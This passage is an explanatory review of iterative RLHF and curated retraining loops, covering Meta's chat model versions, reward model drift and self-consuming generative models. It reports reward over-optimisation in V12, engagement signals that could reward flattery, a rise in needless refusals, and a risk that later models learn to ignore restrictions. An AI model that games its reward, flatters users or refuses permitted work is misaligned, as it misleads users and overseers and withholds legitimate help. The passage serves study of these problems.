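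Unlike LoopTool's gains, these did not shrink steadily, and some of the largest came in V13 and V14. New conversations kept arriving, and the product changed. V9 introduced images on request, and its gain in breadth was measured against a text-only version. V10 let the model send images unprompted. Some of the improvement therefore came from new features. A seven-day test also can't show whether a gain lasted or came from novelty.

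The model became much better at staying in character. The share of answers that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in V2 to 5.8% in V8, with a setback in V5. A language model judged these answers, which came from chats where testers mildly challenged the character. On a broader set of prompts, the share fell less, from about 27% to 16% over all versions. On IFEval, a general instruction-following test, the score rose from 59.2% in V2 to 84.8% in V7, still below the general Llama model's 87.5%.

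Scores on the programming test MBPP fell from 86.0% for the general Llama model to 70.0% for V8 and 55.8% for V14. Scores for school mathematics and general knowledge held steady or rose slightly over the same versions.

Nie and colleagues describe the process as self-correcting because temporary faults disappeared within a few versions, but some faults took longer to disappear. Needless refusals on testers' prompts rose from 17.0% in V4 to 29.0% in V5 and did not return to the earlier level until V10, more than three months later.

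### Comparisons of single training choices

Successive versions differed in many ways at once, so the more informative results come from tests in which the team changed one thing.

In one test, two copies of the same model went through reinforcement learning, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with older versions. The newer prompts gave 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. Both copies generated fresh answers, so only their prompts differed. Each prompt is a conversation so far, including the model's own earlier answers, so an old prompt puts the new model in the middle of a conversation it would not have had. Tang and colleagues had shown that outdated outputs weaken offline training, and this test suggests that outdated prompts can weaken online training too.

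The choice of loss mattered less. With the same starting model and data, GRPO gave 1.52% more breadth than online DPO, perhaps because it uses the scores of all the answers in a group. Nie and colleagues note that several other design choices can affect the result more than the loss does.

The team also changed how it chose difficult prompts, picking those whose answers varied most in score instead of those with the lowest average reward. Averages for different prompts aren't comparable because each prompt's Bradley–Terry scores include an arbitrary constant. In practice, long conversations scored lower, so selecting by average produced four times too many role-play and romantic prompts. Adding a constant does not change the variance. If one prompt's answers score −2.1, −2.0 and −1.9 and another's score 0, 1 and 2, selecting by lowest average picks the first prompt, while selecting by variance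 picks the second, which also gives GRPO clearer differences to learn from. The study gives no engagement figures for this change.

A model can also pick up unwanted style from its prompts. In another experiment, the team removed all emojis from answers before the reward model scored them, so emojis could not affect the score directly. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps because the model was imitating earlier turns in the prompts. The remedy was to clean the prompts as well as the reward model's input.

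### How V12 failed

V12 had the highest win rate of any new version, 70.7%, when the reward model judged answers to users' prompts. But in the live test, breadth did not change and depth fell by 2.9%. On testers' prompts, V12's win rate was 43.7%, the lowest of any version. Nie and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning had pushed the model towards answers that the reward model could not score reliably.

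They then adopted two limits. The reward model's win rate should stay below 65%, ideally around 60%, and they treat a large gap in win rate between the two sets of prompts as a warning. They report that V13 to V15 stayed within these limits, but V14 had a win rate of 68.1% on users' prompts and brought the largest gain in breadth. V11 had also done well at 66.5%. The gap distinguishes V12 from the other versions better, at 27 points for V12, 11 for V14 and less than 6 for the rest. But since only one version failed, there isn't much evidence for either rule.

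A second reward model, which compared two answers directly and was not used in reinforcement learning, did not reveal the problem. It preferred V12's answers 66.8% of the time, more often than it preferred V14's. Both reward models were trained on the same comparisons, so they probably shared the same weaknesses.

Signals from users' behaviour were not a safe replacement. The team trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. Users rarely gave a thumbs-up to clarifying questions, even useful ones, and often gave one at the end of a chat, when thanks and compliments are common. A policy trained on this signal could learn to avoid asking questions and to flatter people. The team therefore used these predictions only to help rank candidate answers for fine-tuning.

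### What engagement leaves out

Breadth and depth measure how often and how much people use the characters, but not whether people benefit. Someone who sends 200 messages because a character is good company raises depth as much as someone who sends 200 and later regrets the time spent. Meta's stated purposes for the product include social connection and well-being, but Nie and colleagues report no measure of either.

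The annotators' comparisons don't measure how months of conversation affect users, because annotators ranked answers by how engaging they were. The tests of tone don't measure this either. The share of answers with positive sentiment rose from 47% in V1 to 63% in V8, which the team counts as an improvement, but flattery would raise it too. Safety checks and tests of instruction-following only catch particular faults in an answer. Measuring the long-term effect would require following users for longer than a week, including those who stopped talking to the model.

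### Reward models that go out of date

The reward model in a loop must also stay accurate as the policy changes. Nie and colleagues tested reward models from four dates on batches of comparisons from the same dates. Each model was trained on every batch up to its own date. The table shows how often each model agreed with annotators who had judged answers in finished conversations; random guessing would agree 50% of the time.

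| Newest training batch | September 2024 | October | November | December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Within about a month, accuracy dropped from around 72% to between 56% and 62%. When annotators chatted with the model themselves, accuracy on the next batch was only 50% to 55%. Retraining restored accuracy without lowering it on older batches.

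A reward model's accuracy on the next batch is probably a better guide for training than its accuracy on its own batch, because the policy keeps changing. The product and its users were also changing, which may explain some of the drop in accuracy.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) explain in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* why more data from the old policy would not solve this. When a reward model can't represent human judgement exactly, training finds the best approximation for the outputs in the training data. Suppose people like brighter images up to a point, but the reward model can only fit a straight line. Trained on dark images, it learns that brighter is better. Once the policy produces very bright images, the line should slope the other way, but training on more dark images would not correct it.

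Their remedy applies importance sampling, which GRPO uses for older rollouts, to the old comparisons. Each pair gets the weight

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_w \mid x)} \cdot \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

If the current policy is three times as likely as the old one to produce the chosen answer and half as likely to produce the rejected one, the pair gets a weight of 1.5. The method periodically retrains the reward model with these weights, without new samples or labels. In experiments on summarisation and chat, it outperformed standard PPO and DPO. But the guarantee on the reward model's error weakens as the largest weight grows, so reweighting can only postpone the next round of labelling.

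*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) describes a method that updates the reward model every round, using pairs of answers from before and after the latest policy update. The method mixes these pairs with first-round preference data labelled by the original reward model. Without the first-round data, the reward model became slightly less accurate, although the effect on the policy was smaller.

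### Over-optimisation across four rounds

Live tests can't show how far a policy has drifted from what people want, because nobody knows the true reward. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, used a simulation in which the true reward is known. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human judges. In each of four rounds, it labelled pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts from the latest policy. They trained a 70-million-parameter reward model on these labels, then used PPO to train a 410-million-parameter policy against it. They ran most settings with eight random seeds.

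After one round, the policy's true reward collapsed below zero once its KL divergence from the starting model exceeded about 200. After four rounds, policies trained afresh from the starting model stayed above zero even at high divergence. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and every method still over-optimised slightly in the fourth.

Wolf and colleagues varied three parts of the loop:

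| Choice | What worked best | How the alternatives did |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons for the reward model | All rounds pooled | A fixed-size sample from all rounds did slightly better than the latest round alone, but both trailed pooling |
| Reward models | The latest one, trained on pooled data | Averaging several brought little with small models, but came close to pooling with larger ones |
| Policy at the start of a round | The original fine-tuned model | Continuing from the last policy did worst; blending policies improved steadily but did not catch up |

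Pooling probably helped largely because it gave the reward model more data, with 4,000 comparisons in the last round instead of 1,000. The policy's starting point also matters, because a policy that continues from the previous round keeps its faults as well as its progress. In these runs, the continued policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its average true reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth. Restarting the policy removes its faults, while the accumulated comparisons preserve the progress.

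Meta's chat loop resembles the best combination because its reward models learned from all earlier comparisons and its training recipe began from a Llama checkpoint. Restarting takes more compute and limits how far a policy can move in one round. The simulated policies were very small and had a very weak KL penalty, so continuing from the last policy may be safer in a run with stronger restraints.

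Retraining the reward model can make its errors worse. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, point out that the policy generates the outputs used to train the next reward model, an influence that ordinary training ignores. The policy exploits the current reward model's errors, and the resulting feedback can reinforce them. In small experiments, this was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true reward.

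Their remedy makes the policy take the next retraining into account. For a reward model trained on ratings with a squared-error loss, their formula for the reward that a far-sighted policy would maximise can be written as

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - c(x,y)\,\big(r(x,y) - U(x,y)\big)$$

Here $r$ is the current score, $U$ is the true value, and $c$ measures how strongly rating this output would change the policy's future scores. With $c = 0.5$, an output with a score of 2.0 and a true value of 1.0 counts as 1.5. An output with a score of 1.0 and a true value of 2.0 also counts as 1.5, so the correction rewards the policy for trying outputs that the reward model undervalues. The method has to estimate the correction because $U$ is unknown in practice. Using Llama-3.2-1B, Gauthier and colleagues obtained better answers with this method than with ordinary repeated training.

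### Retraining on the outputs that people keep

Some loops have no explicit reward model. People pick the outputs they like, and the next model learns to imitate them. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens if this continues. In each round, the model generates $K$ outputs, a person picks one with a probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, where $r(x)$ is the reward of output $x$, and the next model learns the distribution of the chosen outputs exactly. If $K$ is very large, the distribution after $t$ rounds is

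$$p_t(x) \propto p_0(x)\, e^{t\,r(x)}$$

This is the solution of the penalised objective with $\beta = 1/t$, so each round weakens the penalty, much as refreshing the reference policy does. In the waving-hands example, the share of normal hands rises from 40% to 64% after one round, 83% after two and 99% after five. Choosing from only two images slows the process, and the share reaches only 51% after the first round.

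Ferbach and colleagues also proved that each round's guaranteed gain is proportional to the variance of $e^{r(x)}$ across the model's outputs. If the curation standard stays fixed, this variance shrinks as curation removes low-scoring outputs, so later rounds have smaller guaranteed gains.

Repeated rounds do damage by compounding small differences in reward, which can also make a policy abandon good alternatives when the KL penalty is weak. If two equally common views of a correct chopstick grip receive rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, the share of the lower-reward view falls from 50% to 27% after ten rounds and to 0.7% after fifty.

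Experiments on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, showed the same tendency. When the reward was a classifier's probability that an image showed an aeroplane, the model was generating almost only aeroplanes within ten rounds. Rewarding images that the classifier recognised confidently, whatever their class, also made the mix of classes increasingly uneven. When two thirds of the training images were real, the classes stayed roughly balanced and the average reward still rose.

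People's tastes may also adapt to what they see. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, add this adaptation to the theory and prove that a loop without real data can settle on whichever kind of output had an early advantage. In their CIFAR-10 runs, simulated users who initially preferred aeroplanes raised the share of aeroplanes from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds, and users who initially preferred cats drove the model towards cats. These preferences were extreme from the start and adapted by only 1% per round, so the runs mainly show the effect of curation rather than changing tastes.

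With 90% real data, both runs stayed close to balanced. The theorem guarantees the same outcome from any starting preferences, but with this experiment's settings, the guarantee holds only if at most about one image in ten billion is synthetic. The experiments are therefore the better guide to how much real data a team needs.

Choosing the real data carefully can reduce how much is needed. Wei and colleagues aimed to keep each of four classes, which they treated as expensive to collect, at 8% or more of the output. Adding mainly the real images needed for this goal worked with 67% synthetic data. Adding equal numbers from every class failed at 50% synthetic data and worked at 20%, but then cost about 50% more than the targeted mix. However, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that a limited amount of real data failed to protect a model when some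 of the people choosing images were trying to mislead it.

Another remedy is to curate with more than one standard. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, analyse a loop in which one reward governs a share $q$ of the choices and a different reward governs the rest. If the two rewards favour clearly separate kinds of output, the model keeps producing both. The long-run share $a$ of the first kind lies between two limits:

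$$\frac{q - \kappa_1}{1 - \kappa_1} \le a \le \frac{q}{1 - \kappa_2}$$

The constants $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ measure how much each reward also favours the other kind of image. If realistic and painterly images each win half of the choices and both constants are 0.1, realistic images end up as 44% to 56% of the output. The theory assumes that curation never favours a third kind, and it doesn't guarantee variety within either kind.

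*The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) studies a loop in which a model's owner filters outputs and the public then chooses among them. It proves that no repeated curation of this kind can simultaneously preserve diversity, give the owner and the public equal influence, and make the outcome independent of the starting point.

These theories all describe models trained to imitate the chosen outputs. Training with preference pairs, older data and a frozen reference policy would not follow the same formulas, but reviewers' small preferences could still add up from round to round.

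### Curation as a hidden reward

Repeated curation can teach a model real skills. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) imitate a cycle in which people publish a model's useful answers and developers train the next model on them. Qwen3 4B attempted 1,000 planning puzzles in each of three domains: Blocksworld (restacking blocks), Rovers (directing robots on Mars) and Sokoban (pushing boxes through a maze). A program checked every solution, and the next generation trained on the shortest correct plan for each puzzle from all generations so far.

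After five generations, the model solved about three times as many puzzles in Blocksworld and Sokoban and five times as many in Rovers. To see how much curation contributed, the team also ran the Blocksworld loop without it:

| Generation | Puzzles solved with curation | Puzzles solved without curation |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.0 | 52.0 |
| 1 | 109.6 | 71.0 |
| 2 | 132.0 | 82.0 |
| 3 | 148.6 | 84.3 |
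| 4 | 142.0 | 84.0 |
| 5 | 154.0 | 79.3 |

The fifth generation needed 356 training examples with curation and 4,017 without. Training and testing used the same puzzles, so part of the gain may come from memorising earlier solutions. But later generations also solved puzzles that needed longer plans. In Blocksworld, most of the original model's plans had up to 20 steps, while the fifth generation produced many with up to 35. Progress slowed after the third generation, and runs of up to ten generations showed no sign of collapse.

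Corrêa and colleagues prove that this procedure is a form of reinforcement learning. With a reward of 1 for outputs that pass the check and 0 for those that fail, the update has the same direction as imitating the accepted outputs, scaled by $N_+/N$, where $N_+$ of the $N$ outputs pass. Solutions from earlier generations add a correction because a different policy produced them. The rejected outputs contribute nothing to the update, whereas GRPO would make them less likely.

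In the puzzles, the reward is explicit because a program defines a correct plan. On the internet, people decide which outputs to share, and their reasons may include humour, flattery or agreement with their opinions as well as accuracy. Developers who train on the shared outputs optimise for all of these without specifying them. Corrêa and colleagues warn that this implicit reward could work against safety training and that biases in the selection could build up over generations of models. For example, if people mostly share answers in which a model ignored its restrictions, the next model may learn to ignore them more often.

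Reviewers in a planned loop also reward some features unintentionally, because the outputs they accept differ in incidental ways from those they reject. Meta's chat team looked for such differences by comparing accepted and rejected answers on features that nobody had asked for, such as length, emojis and phrases like "I feel like". It repeated the comparison on the model's own answers after each stage of training, which can show at which stage a habit began. This method detects only the features that someone has thought to measure.
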